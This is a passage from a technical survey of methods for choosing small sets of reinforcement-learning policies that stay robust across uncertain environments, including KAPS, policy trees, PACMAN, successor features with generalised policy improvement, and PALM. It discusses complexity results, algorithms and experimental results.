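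Engelen and colleagues study this problem for regret. Certifying a set means deciding whether its largest regret is at most some threshold t. Suppose the game also has an option that always returns 1, which the player hasn't prepared. The set passes if, for all x and y between 0 and 1,

1 − xy ≤ t, or x ≤ t, or y ≤ t

The set fails if a single pair of values violates all three conditions at once. Here that happens for every t below 0.618.

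The class ∀R (read "for all reals") contains the problems that ask whether a statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real values of its variables. Engelen and colleagues prove that certifying a set is ∀R-complete, even with rectangular uncertainty, deterministic members and no cycles. This means that the problem is in ∀R and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. One difficulty is that the worst-case environment may involve irrational numbers. In the coin game, the worst value of x is exactly (√5 − 1)/2, which is irrational.

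The maximum over members causes this result. With rectangular uncertainty and no cycles, the largest difference between the returns of two given policies occurs at a corner of the uncertainty set. There may be very many corners, and the comparison is already hard (coNP-complete), but a counterexample is easy to write down. Each additional member adds an inequality that the same environment must satisfy, and simple inequalities can together express complicated conditions. For example, two inequalities can keep a probability z close to the product of two other probabilities, x and y, and more inequalities can then build longer products from z.

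Without rectangularity, the same difficulty arises even with one policy. If each of d consecutive steps succeeds with the same unknown probability x, the chance of passing all of them is x^d. Engelen and colleagues combine such chains with fixed probabilities and suitable payoffs to make a policy's return equal to a given polynomial. Certifying zero regret then means proving that a polynomial is never positive.

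| Task, measured by regret | Rectangular uncertainty | Any convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Certify one policy | coNP-hard, in ∀R | ∀R-complete |
| Certify a given set | ∀R-complete | ∀R-complete |
| Find one policy | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in ∃∀R | ∀R-hard, in ∃∀R |
| Find a set of at most k | Hard already at k = 1, exact class unknown | ∃∀R-complete |

Here, a convex polytope is a set of transition probabilities defined by linear inequalities, and the policies sought may randomise. The class ∃∀R adds a choice before the universal statement, so the problem is to decide whether there are numbers for which the inequalities hold for all values of some other numbers. In the bottom row, the first group of numbers gives the members' action probabilities and the second gives the environment. Finding a set is complete for this class even if the discount is fixed at 1/2, the process has no cycles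 apart from its final states, and each uncertain choice has only two outcomes. A computer can solve all these problems with polynomial memory, but it may need exponential time.

In the rectangular column, the difficulty depends heavily on whether the objective is worst-case return or regret. For worst-case return, the robust Bellman update efficiently finds the best single policy, and no larger set can improve on it. Regret compares a policy with the best policy for the same environment. If two policies use none of the same uncertain transitions, nature can help one and harm the other independently, so comparing them is easy. If they share transitions, whatever harms one may also harm the other, and the worst case depends on both effects.

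These theorems describe the hardest cases. With two unknown parameters, as in the coin game, a fine grid gives a good estimate. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Checking a sample of points can show that a set is worse than it seemed, but it can't prove that the set is good enough without some limit on how returns vary between those points.

### Why gradients give little help

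Many learned policies are neural networks. Training repeatedly changes their weights a little along the gradient, the direction that most improves the objective. For the set value, the gradient usually involves only the member that is best in the worst environment, so a small change to any other member has no effect on the value.

Suppose the driver starts with C and D, a slower version of C that returns 5 in every environment. Shifting C slightly towards B improves the return in M1 but reduces it in M2, where the pass is closed. M2 is then the worst environment, so the next step shifts C back. Because C is already the best single policy, this can continue indefinitely without raising the set value above 6. Turning C into A and D into B would raise the set value to 9. But while the steps are small, D is never the best member in the worst environment, so training never changes it.

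One remedy is to replace the maximum with a weighted average, so that every member receives some signal. Ge and colleagues do something similar when they place their k points, because the number of tasks covered changes in jumps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. They substitute an objective in which each task divides its weight among all the points and incurs a penalty if its weighted average distance from them exceeds ε. If some set of k points covers every task, this objective has the same best solutions as the original problem, but otherwise the solutions may differ. It can also have poor local optima, so they suggest starting from the result of a greedy method.

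Training must also identify the member and environment that determine the set value, which requires an estimate for every pair. With five members, 100 environments and ten episodes per pair, that takes 5,000 episodes, yet the update uses the gradient for only one pair. Noise makes mistakes likely, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high and the lowest too low. After a few unlucky episodes, training can target the wrong environment.

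Filling in a table of candidates beforehand also takes a lot of computing time. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, Ge and colleagues needed about 40 hours on one graphics processor to train a single policy for a million steps. At that rate, training a separate policy for each of their 30 training tasks would take about 1,200 hours. They instead group the tasks first and train only three policies.

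All of this assumes that the designer can produce the environments in which the set will be judged. If they come from an unknown distribution, a sample may miss the worst one. An environment that turns up once in 1,000 draws is absent from a sample of 100 about 90% of the time, and a minimum computed from that sample can't include it. Ge and colleagues therefore require only that the set work for most new tasks. Kumar and colleagues train in a single environment, so they can't compute a minimum over several.

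## Computing a set when the environments are known

A designer who can list the environments, or describe them with a few parameters, can often compute a good set of policies, although the hardness results rule out a fast method that always works. The main methods group environments where the same policy works well, so choosing k policies amounts to dividing the environments into k groups and finding one policy for each.

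### Policies as groups of environments

Lutz and colleagues prove that these two problems have the same optimal value when the measure is the largest regret.

Any division of the environments into k groups, with a policy for each group, gives a set of policies. In every environment, the best policy in the set does at least as well as the policy for that environment's group, so the set's largest regret is no higher than the grouping's.

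Any set of k policies also gives a grouping, in which each environment goes to the member that does best there. In each group, the policy with the lowest maximum regret has a maximum no higher than that of the member that defined the group. The grouping's maximum regret is therefore no higher than the set's. Since the optimum over sets and the optimum over groupings are each no higher than the other, they are equal. The same argument works for worst-case return.

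On the mountain roads, A takes the tunnel (closed in M1), B takes the pass (closed in M2) and C takes the long road. There are three ways to divide the environments into two groups.

| Groups | Policy for each group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| M0 and M2 / M1 | A / B | 0 |
| M0 and M1 / M2 | B / A | 1 |
| M1 and M2 / M0 | C / A | 4 |

The top two rows contain the same pair of policies, but the second has a regret of 1 because its grouping assigns B to M0, where a driver free to choose would take A. A good set can therefore look worse than it is under a poor grouping, but not under the best one.

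### KAPS: an exact search

KAPS, the algorithm of Lutz and colleagues, finds the optimal set for a finite list of environments. It uses branch and bound, which splits the possible solutions into smaller and smaller classes and computes a limit on how good any solution in each class could be. If that limit is no better than the best solution found so far, the algorithm discards the class. KAPS runs one such search over groupings and another over policies inside it.

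The inner search looks for the best single policy for a group. Each branch either fixes an action in some state or forbids that action. For each branch, KAPS solves every environment separately under the branch's restrictions and compares the result with the unrestricted optimum. The largest loss is a lower bound on the branch's regret, because a shared policy in that branch can't do better in an environment than the best policy for that environment alone.

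Suppose the driver may prepare one policy and KAPS has already found C, whose largest regret is 4. If the driver must take the tunnel, he gets 0 in M1 instead of 9, so that branch has a regret of at least 9. If he may not take it, he gets at most 6 in M2 instead of 10, so that branch has a regret of at least 4. Neither branch can beat C, so KAPS can prove that C is optimal without fully evaluating B.

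A search like this discards more if it finds good policies early. KAPS therefore averages the transition probabilities and rewards of the environments in the group, solves the resulting MDP and tests its optimal policy on the group. It branches next on the undecided state that this policy visits most.

The outer search assigns environments to groups one at a time. Its bound works because adding an environment to a group can never lower the group's smallest attainable regret. Any group containing both M1 and M2, for example, has a regret of at least 4, so once KAPS has a set of policies with a regret below 4, it can discard every grouping that puts those two together. It starts with the environments that conflict most with others so that it can discard bad groupings early.

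KAPS returns an optimal set if it runs to the end. If it stops early, it returns the best set it has found and a lower bound on the regret of any set.

Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with other algorithms at k = 1, because no earlier method handled larger sets in this setting. They used 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes each. KAPS had the lowest regret on 11 of them, but at least one other method tied with it on eight of those. It was strictly better only on the two disaster-rescue problems and a taxi problem. On the taxi problem, its regret was 12.5 and the next best was 21.3. On the two problems where KAPS did not have the lowest regret, a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) did best, by a margin of 0.01.

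KAPS has a clearer advantage in proving that its answers are optimal. It did so on nine problems, compared with three for the integer program, and the remaining methods can't prove optimality at all. A much simpler method takes the optimal policy for each environment, tests it on all the others and keeps the best. It matched KAPS on five problems in about a second or less, but a user would not have known that its answers were optimal.

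In all six kinds of problem, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one. On the smallest frozen lake, the best single policy has a regret of 1.00, the largest possible, and a second policy reduces this to essentially zero. The goal is in a corner with two neighbouring cells. One layout has a hole to the left of the goal and another has a hole above it, so the two layouts require different routes. A further layout has holes in both places, so no policy can reach the goal and every set has a worst-case return of 0.

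KAPS found an optimal pair of policies for a maintenance problem with 100 environments, and proved it optimal, within about 100 seconds on a laptop, although there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide the environments into two groups. It did the same for a maintenance problem with 501 states. Maintenance is probably a favourable case, because only prices differ between its environments. The number of states is a poor guide to how long the search will take. After five minutes on a frozen lake with 64 states and five layouts, KAPS had found a single policy with a regret of 0.84 and had proved only that no policy had a regret below 0.67.

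### Policy trees for very large families

KAPS has to treat each environment individually, which is infeasible when there are millions. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2024) avoids this by fixing the required probability of reaching a target instead of the number of policies. For every environment in the family, its method finds a policy that meets the requirement or proves that none exists, and it is designed to use few policies overall. The designer describes the family as a program with some constants left open, such as the position of a chair in a room that a delivery robot has to cross.

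The method works recursively:

1. Look for one policy for the whole family by solving a game. The robot picks an action, and then an opponent picks the environment in which that action takes effect. If the robot can still reach the target with the required probability, its policy works in every environment.
2. If not, let the robot choose the environment as well as the action. If it still falls short, no environment in the family has an adequate policy.
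3. Otherwise, split the family in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

The splits form a tree, and each branch ends in a policy or in a proof that no policy is good enough.

In the game, the opponent may pick a different environment in every state, as if the family were rectangular. This makes the game easier to solve but too pessimistic. Suppose the driver requires a return of 9. The opponent picks M1 if the driver takes the tunnel and M2 if he takes the pass, so the driver can secure only 6, by taking the long road. If the driver chooses the environment himself, he can get 10. These two results don't settle whether a single policy can meet the requirement in every environment. Because the opponent needed both M1 and M2 to close the two roads, the method puts them in different parts. With M0 and M1 in one part and M2 in the other, policy B meets the requirement in the first part and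 policy A in the second.

Once the tree is complete, the method removes redundant policies. It tests whether one part's policy also works in the neighbouring part, and merges two policies if they prescribe the same action in every state both can reach. In a planning problem for a planetary rover, this reduced about 38,000 policies to 69.

In one case, a set of 246 policies covered 94 million environments and took less than half an hour to compute. Solving the environments one at a time covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours.

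The method does badly when the opponent's freedom to change the environment affects the game too much. In one test, a robot had to bring coffee to four desks whose positions varied, in a room without obstacles. A single policy that visits every cell of the room would work for all 6,561 arrangements. The method can't find this policy, because the opponent can keep moving a desk away from the robot as long as at least two arrangements remain. It produced 2,238 policies instead.

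A designer limited to k policies could raise the required probability step by step until the tree needs more than k. Because the tree may use more policies than necessary, this search can stop too early, but each tree it produces gives a valid guarantee for the environments that tree covers.

Bossens and Sobey (2022), in *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity*, study how few neural-network policies are enough for a set of tasks. They define task capacity as the number of tasks divided by the smallest number of policies that achieves within a chosen fraction of the optimal reward on every task. Their learner learns which policy to use for each task during training. When a task comes up, it usually runs the policy with the best average reward on that task so far, occasionally tries another, and trains whichever it runs. On 27 versions of a pole-balancing task, this reduced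 the number of policies by a factor of up to five.

### Clustering candidate policies

A continuous family of environments cannot be divided up as a finite list can. One alternative is to compute a policy once the parameters are known. *Suboptimal coverings for continuous spaces of control tasks* (2021) notes that self-tuning controllers of this kind rely on computing the new policy quickly. When that is too slow, the designer can prepare policies in advance for different regions of the parameter range.

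Engelen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Divide the range of each unknown parameter into ten equal parts, so that two parameters give 100 cells.
2. Compute the optimal policy at the midpoint of each cell. These are the candidates.
3. Score every candidate on every cell by subtracting its lowest return in the cell from the optimal return at the midpoint. Each candidate now has a regret profile of 100 numbers.
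4. Sort the profiles into k clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places k centres so as to minimise the total squared distance from each profile to its nearest centre. Keep the candidate closest to each centre.

The robust Bellman update computes the lowest return in a cell, treating the transitions within the cell as independent. This underestimates the lowest return, but the error is limited because the cells are small.

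They tested the method on two problems. In one, a controller regulates the temperature and humidity of a data centre and processes a queue of jobs, without knowing how well the cooling works or how strongly outside conditions counteract it. In the other, a drone must get past a wall to reach a landing pad. It can take a low corridor through the wall, where it is exposed to wind, or fly over the wall, which is dangerous if the drone tends to lose altitude. The best route depends on which hazard is greater. To estimate regret, they drew 1,000 random parameter values, computed the regret of the best policy in the set for each, and took the largest. The table gives averages over three repetitions.

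| Problem | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, 330 states | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 1.79 | 0.80 |
| Drone, 98 states | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Drone, 358 states | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Drone, 1,813 states | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

Regret is measured in discounted probability of landing for the drone and in energy and penalties for the data centre, so the two problems are on different scales. Building the candidates and their profiles took between 44 seconds and 46 minutes.

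These figures underestimate the true largest regret, because the worst parameter values may not be among the 1,000 sampled. The estimates also varied considerably between repetitions. With seven policies, the data centre's estimated regret was 2.81 in one repetition and 1.17 in another.

The gain from the second policy is also hard to interpret, because the policy at k = 1 is chosen for being closest to the average profile, without regard to its worst score, and isn't the best single policy. On the smallest drone problem, the cell scores include a candidate whose worst score is 0.039, so choosing a better single policy would probably have made the gain from the second one smaller.

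Engelen and colleagues give the corresponding figure for the data centre, 41.50, and note that their sets beat it at every k. The single policy chosen at k = 1 also beats it, with 14.28, even though that policy comes from the same pool of candidates and no candidate can beat the best one on the same measure. This happens because 41.50 comes from the pessimistic cell scores and 14.28 from sampled points, so the comparison is little evidence of the value of a set.

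Clustering groups candidates that behave alike without measuring the largest regret of the resulting set, so a few cells where every chosen policy does badly may barely affect the clusters. The table of scores could also be used to reduce the largest regret directly, for instance with the covering algorithm of Krause and colleagues. Computing the table is the larger obstacle. With ten divisions per parameter, it takes 10,000 evaluations for two parameters, a million for three and 100 million for four.

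### PACMAN: good performance on most tasks

Solving 100 environments exactly is feasible when each has a few hundred states, but training a single neural network policy for a simulated robot may take days. PACMAN, by Ge and colleagues, therefore groups the tasks before training and trains only one policy per group. It works on the covering problem described earlier, in which each task is a list of numbers and k points must lie within ε of as many tasks as possible.

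When the number of coordinates is small, PACMAN uses what Ge and colleagues call the greedy intersection algorithm:

1. For each coordinate, sort the tasks by their value and list the groups that fit into an interval of width 2ε. The tasks in such a group can share a point in that coordinate.
2. Choose one group for each coordinate so that as many tasks as possible belong to all the chosen groups.
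3. Place a point at the centre of the tasks found, remove those tasks and repeat until there are k points.

For the earlier example of target speeds (10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, with ε = 1), the groups are 10 and 12, 20 and 22, and 100 alone, so the first two points are 11 and 21. (The centre has to be the middle of the interval. The published pseudocode uses the average of the tasks, which can lie more than ε from one of them if the others are bunched together.)

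Nearby tasks can share a policy if rewards change smoothly with the task parameters. Suppose all tasks have the same dynamics, and a difference of ε in the parameters changes the reward at any step by at most Lε. Any policy's return then differs between two such tasks by at most Lε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γʰ), where h is the last step. A policy that is optimal for one task therefore falls short of the optimal return in the other by at most twice this amount, because its own return may drop by up to this amount and the return of the other task's optimal policy may rise by up to the same amount.

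The guarantee for the grouping depends on the number n of training tasks. Let c* be the share of all tasks that the best k points would cover. If n is at least 9 ln(5/α)/(2β²), then with probability at least 1 − α the algorithm covers a share of at least

(1 − 1/e)(c* − kβ)

For three policies, 95% confidence and β = 0.05, this takes about 8,290 training tasks and guarantees only 54% coverage, even if full coverage is possible. With 100 training tasks, kβ is above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The running time grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. For longer descriptions, Ge and colleagues place the points by gradient descent instead.

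The experiments therefore have to be judged on their results alone. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, a two-legged runner had to run at various speeds and a humanoid had to walk in various directions, with 100 tasks for training and 100 new ones for testing. In Meta-World, a robot arm trained on 30 manipulation tasks, such as opening a door, and was tested on 20 new ones. These tasks have no natural numerical description, so a language model converted a few sentences describing each task into 50 numbers. PACMAN trained three policies in each case. The results below were measured after every method received a short period of further training on the new tasks.

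| Test | PACMAN | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, average return | −54 | −138 |
| Humanoid, average return | 2,087 | 1,706 |
| Robot arm, success rate | 60% | 44% |

The best alternative was VariBAD in the MuJoCo tests and MOORE on the robot arm. PACMAN used both methods to train its members, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of dividing the tasks. The extra capacity of three networks over one is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the way tasks were grouped also mattered in a further test on the robot arm. Without further training, the success rate was 48% with PACMAN's groups, 33% with the best standard clustering method, and 25% with random groups.

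In another series of robot-arm tests, the success rate rose from 31% with one policy to 50% with two and 62% with three, then fell to 35% with four. In theory, adding policies never lowers the best attainable value, but that assumes the designer can find the best policy for every group. With only 30 training tasks, each extra group leaves fewer tasks for the others to learn from, and Ge and colleagues think this made the policies worse at new tasks.

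All these figures are averages over tasks. On the runner, PACMAN did better than k-means clustering on most tasks and worse on a few outliers. Its objective rewards this trade-off, which makes the method a poor choice when the outliers are the dangerous cases.

### What each method needs and gives up

| Method | Needs | Guarantees | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAPS | A finite list of fully specified MDPs | The optimal set, or a lower bound on regret if it stops early | Randomised policies, policies with memory, very large families |
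| Policy trees | A program that describes the family, and a required success probability | Every policy meets the requirement throughout its group | Control over the number of policies |
| Clustered candidates | A full model with two or three uncertain parameters | Nothing beyond a sampled estimate | Direct control of the largest regret |
| PACMAN | A simulator, and tasks described by numbers | A minimum share of well-served tasks, if there are few coordinates and many training tasks | The hardest tasks |

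The methods also differ in how they measure similarity between environments. PACMAN compares descriptions of the environments, which takes about a second once the descriptions exist. Engelen and colleagues compare regret profiles, which requires far more computation but is more reliable, because a slight increase in wind can make a different route best and two very different winds may leave the best route unchanged. A designer with enough computation to evaluate candidates should therefore group environments by how policies perform in them.

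For a short list of environments with modest state spaces, KAPS is the natural choice, since even an unfinished run shows how much the set could still improve. Lutz and colleagues suggest that sampling could extend it to continuous families. One way would be to run KAPS on a sample, search the full family for the environment where the resulting set does worst, add that environment to the sample and repeat. The regret that KAPS proves optimal for the sample is a lower bound for the whole family, because adding environments can't make the problem easier. If the search finds no environment where the set's regret is much higher than that bound, the set is close to optimal, provided the search hasn't missed the worst environment.

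## When only the reward changes

Clustering candidate policies requires scoring each one in every environment, and the number of evaluations grows quickly with the number of uncertain parameters. If the environments share their dynamics and differ only in their rewards, most of this work is unnecessary, because a given policy behaves the same way in every environment and one evaluation can be used for all of them. For example, a warehouse robot crosses the same floor every day, while the value of each item changes with the orders.

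### Return as a dot product

Suppose that every step of a run produces a list φ of d numbers, called features, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ. The features mean the same thing in every environment, so the weights w are all that distinguishes one environment from another. The successor features of a policy are the discounted feature totals it can expect to collect:

ψ(π) = E( φ at step 0 + γ · φ at step 1 + γ² · φ at step 2 + … )

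The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so the return is

J(π, w) = w · ψ(π)

A robot stands in a corridor, with a red item two moves to its left and a blue item three moves to its right. One feature equals 1 when the robot collects the red item, and the other equals 1 when it collects the blue one. Under policy L, the robot walks left and stops at the red item. Under policy R, it walks right and stops at the blue one. With γ = 0.9, L has successor features (0.9, 0) and R has (0, 0.81). If red is worth 10 and blue 20, the returns are 9 and 16.2, and calculating them doesn't require running either policy again. Scoring five policies in 100 environments that differ only in reward therefore takes five evaluations instead of 500.

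The rewards must be linear in the chosen features. For instance, a bonus for collecting both items isn't a weighted sum of these two features, so the designer would have to add a third.

### Picking one member or switching between members

*Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies the set objective for families of this kind. Once the weights are known, the paper's set-max policy runs the member with the highest w · ψ from start to finish. The worst-case return of the set-max policy is the set value.

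Generalised policy improvement, or GPI, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes a new choice at every step. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following member i from then on. In state s, GPI takes the action

arg max over a ( max over i of Qᵢ(s, a) )

If the designer has computed successor features for each starting state and action, every Qᵢ is again a dot product with w, so a new reward requires no further training.

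Suppose both items are worth 10. The set-max policy runs L and returns 9. GPI also goes left and collects the red item on its second move. L would collect nothing more from there, but R would reach the blue item in five moves, so GPI turns round. It collects the blue item on the seventh move, for a total of 9 + 10 × 0.9⁶ = 14.31.

GPI never does worse than the best member. If an agent uses GPI for one step and then follows whichever member gave the chosen action its score, its return is at least as high as if it had followed any one member throughout, because each member's own action was among the options. The same comparison applies at the next state, so using GPI for two steps is at least as good as using it for one, and so on. As the number of steps grows, the return approaches that of using GPI throughout.

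The set value is therefore also a lower bound on the value of the GPI policy. But GPI can produce behaviour that no single member shows. A hospital that has validated five treatment protocols hasn't validated every way of switching between them, so the set-max policy is the right model for such a user.

### Adding a policy for the worst reward

Zahavy and colleagues allow every weight vector of length at most 1. This covers all directions, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. They also multiply successor features by 1 − γ, which keeps each coordinate between 0 and 1. Their algorithm builds a set as follows:

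1. Train a policy for a random reward.
2. Find the weights w under which the best member of the current set returns least.
3. Train a new policy for w.
4. If it returns more under w than the current members do, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 minimises the largest of several linear functions of w. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is global and a standard solver can find the worst reward. When the dynamics vary instead, even checking a given set of policies can be very hard. Step 3 is ordinary reinforcement learning.

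Their main theorem is that every policy added in this way strictly raises the set value. The greedy method had no such guarantee and stalled on the mountain roads. The guarantee holds here because each set has only one worst reward. Features are never negative but weights can be, so the set value is below zero unless some policy collects no features. If two different weight vectors were both worst, the one halfway between them would be at least as bad and shorter than 1. Stretching it to length 1 would make the negative return even lower, so the first two could not have been worst. Adding a policy that does better under the only worst reward therefore raises the minimum.

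Zahavy and colleagues also prove that when the algorithm stops, no single additional policy can raise the set value. If step 3 always finds an optimal policy, no set of any size can do better. The optimal return under w is then no higher than the set value, so the set value has reached the full-information bound, which no set can exceed. But the algorithm doesn't solve the problem for a fixed k. If the designer stops it after three policies, a different three might have a higher set value.

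The active members are those whose return under the worst reward equals the set value. Dropping all the others saves memory and leaves the set value unchanged, but a dropped member may have been the best one under some other reward.

The set value cannot exceed −1/√d if exactly one of the d features equals 1 at each step and the rest equal 0, as when each feature marks whether the robot is in a particular region of the map. The scaled successor features of every policy then add up to 1. The weight vector whose entries are all −1/√d has length 1, and every policy returns exactly −1/√d under it. With five features, the limit is about −0.45.

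### The grid world and the simulated robots

The first tests used a ten-by-ten grid with four kinds of item and a fifth feature for empty cells. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps. The set reached its optimal value after three iterations. GPI did better than the set-max policy under the reward that was worst for the set-max policy, but nobody knows how to compute the reward that is worst for GPI. In a version with ten features, the algorithm's sets had better worst-case returns than two baseline sets, one with a policy for each feature in turn and the other with policies for random rewards.

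Zahavy and colleagues then drew 500 rewards uniformly from the unit ball and measured the average return. Their algorithm reached an average of 0.07 with two policies, while each baseline needed four. To reach 0.1, it needed four policies, while the baselines needed seven and nine. The algorithm doesn't optimise this average. The results are more impressive than they look, because any single policy averages about zero on this test. Each reward w is as likely as its opposite, −w, and a policy's returns on the two cancel, so the entire 0.1 comes from choosing a policy from the set after seeing the reward.

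The other tests used six simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, including a two-legged runner and a fish. The features were the positions and velocities of the body, between 3 and 24 numbers in all. Each new policy trained for two million steps, and the worst-case return kept improving as the sets grew. The policies included several ways of moving and some poses that resembled yoga, although nothing in the objective rewards differences between members. (Other methods use diversity directly as a training signal.)

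None of these comparisons includes the best single policy. Each set starts from one policy trained for a random reward, so its improvement doesn't show that a set is better than one well-chosen policy, and in the worst case a set is no better.

### Why one randomised policy is enough in the worst case

Suppose that someone who doesn't know the reward draws a member at random before each run, taking member i with probability pᵢ. The successor features of this mixture are the weighted average Σ pᵢψᵢ. If the possible weights w form a closed, bounded and convex set, then

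set value = min over w ( max over i of w · ψᵢ )

= min over w ( max over p of w · Σ pᵢψᵢ )

= max over p ( min over w of w · Σ pᵢψᵢ )

The second line equals the first because, for a known w, the best mixture puts all its probability on the best member. The third line, which is the worst-case return of the best mixture, follows from the minimax theorem. Knowing the reward before choosing a member therefore does not improve the worst-case return over that of the best mixture, as Buchheim and Kurtz found for linear costs.

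A single memoryless policy can reproduce the mixture. In each state, it takes each action as often as the mixture does, with later visits discounted. It then has the same expected discounted number of visits to every state-action pair, and so the same return under every reward. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) uses these visit counts to prove that the maximum and minimum can be swapped for any convex set of rewards. If policies may randomise, V(k) is therefore the same for every k. Rectangular dynamics led to a similar limit, but there a deterministic policy was enough.

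The mountain roads example showed this effect. A (the tunnel) and B (the pass) together guaranteed 9, but once the family included weighted averages of M0, M1 and M2, no set could guarantee more than the 6 that C (the long road) guarantees alone. Tolls can produce such a family. If every road stays open but the tunnel toll is 10 in M1 and the pass toll is 9 in M2, the returns in the three environments are the same as before. The tolls can also be set to any weighted average of their values in the three environments.

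Zahavy and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they discuss single policies. For one policy, the worst reward of length 1 points in the opposite direction to ψ, so the return is minus the length of ψ. They therefore note that the best single policy is the one with the shortest vector of successor features. By the equation above, the value of a set is minus the length of the shortest average of its members' vectors, so the smallest-norm policy and the algorithm's final set have the same worst case. For example, a policy that spends equal time in each of d regions has successor features of length 1/√d and reaches the −1/√d limit alone. Zahavy and colleagues treat the two approaches as different ways to the same goal and correctly point out that they find different policies.

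The limit doesn't apply if policies must be deterministic. For example, suppose a machine has four settings, each producing a different feature, and a deterministic policy always uses the same setting. The worst case is −1 for one setting, −0.71 for two, −0.58 for three and −0.5 for all four. A policy that picks a setting at random also has a worst case of −0.5, but only as an average over its random choices. Someone who can't accept a gamble, or a regulator who won't approve one, still has a reason to prepare the four settings separately.

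### What a set still improves

Even with convex rewards and randomised policies, a set can have lower regret and a higher average return than a single policy. The minimax argument doesn't carry over to regret, because the optimal return also changes with w. The table shows this for the tolls. The averages give equal weight to M0, M1 and M2, and the other columns allow every toll in between.

| Prepared | Worst-case return | Largest regret | Average return |
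|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C nine times in ten, otherwise A | 5.4 | 3.6 | 6.07 |
| A and B | 4.74 | 1.26 | 9.67 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 0 | 9.67 |

The mixture of C and A has the smallest maximum regret of any single policy. Having both A and B available reduces the maximum regret by about two-thirds, although their worst-case return is lower than C's. A haulage firm that will face many different tolls should therefore prepare both A and B. A driver who must earn at least 6 needs C, and adding A and B would not raise the guaranteed return.

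### Covering many preferences

Convex families of rewards are common in practice. When users weigh several objectives differently, each user corresponds to a weighting, and the average of two weightings is another weighting. For each weighting, researchers preparing sets of policies for these families usually compare the best policy in the set with the optimal policy. These comparisons measure forms of regret, so the sets can still be useful despite the limit on worst-case return.

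A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every weighting and so has zero regret. As Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, its size often grows exponentially with the number of features. GPI can manage with fewer policies. If the members are optimal for the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and their successor features are exact, GPI's loss under a new w is at most

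2/(1 − γ) × (length of the longest feature vector) × (distance from w to the nearest wᵢ)

This bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and vectors of length at most 1, no return can exceed 10, but the bound allows a loss of 2 at a distance of only 0.1.

Alegre and colleagues reduce the number of members further with the option keyboard, which adds a learned policy that gives GPI a different weight vector in each state. The robot can then follow one set of priorities at first and another later. Their algorithm finds a set of policies that lets the option keyboard act optimally under every weighting, and this set is no larger than the smallest convex coverage set. In Minecart, a standard test with three features, the method came close to optimal performance with two or three members. In a robot-arm task, its advantage over a method based on GPI grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. However,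 the policy that combines the members also needs training, and it received half of the training budget in these tests. Anyone inspecting the system must check that policy too, so the number of members understates the work.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, consider disagreement about fairness. A policy gives each stakeholder a total reward, and a parameter p determines how these totals combine into one score. At p = 1 the score is the average, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the total of the worst-off person. For a fixed policy, the score never falls as p rises. So if a policy's score at one value of p is at least a fraction α of the best possible score at some higher value, the policy is good enough everywhere in between. The algorithm trains a policy for a very low p, searches for the highest p it can cover, and starts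 again from there. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The number of stakeholders doesn't appear in this bound.

In a simulation of aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, one policy achieved at least 71% of the best score at every p tested, a set of two achieved 90% and a set of four achieved 99.8%. For a health programme that chooses which mothers to telephone, one policy achieved 92% and a set of two achieved 98%. In the disaster simulation, a variant of the algorithm that needs less computation found a single policy that achieved 88.5%, so the gain from a second policy is smaller there than the first figures suggest.

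The same problem arises when developers train a language model to be both helpful and harmless. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM, an algorithm that selects a few models to cover every weighting of d reward functions. PALM lays a grid over the weightings, trains models for some of them, and removes the models it doesn't need. The optimal value is a convex function of the weights, so halfway between two weightings it can't exceed the average of the optimal values at those two. If an existing model comes close to that average at the halfway point, PALM doesn't need to train another one there.

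PALM's guarantee has two tolerances, μ for proportional error and α for absolute error, and the number of models is at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1)

With two rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this allows 556 models, far too many to be useful for planning, but the experiments needed very few. In one test with a reward for helpfulness and another for safety, each "policy" was a setting for blending the outputs of two models. The table shows the largest percentage shortfall from the best available score across 100 random weightings.

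| Settings kept | PALM | Evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 61% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |

Most of the benefit came from the second setting, and with two settings, even spacing did equally well. PALM also tried more settings than it kept, including eight to choose the final four, while the baseline tried only the ones it reported. PALM's advantage was clearer with four rewards, where two models it chose had a largest shortfall of 18%, compared with 49% for evenly spaced weights. PALM trained 11 or 12 models to select its largest set of five, although its grid contained 14,911 weightings.

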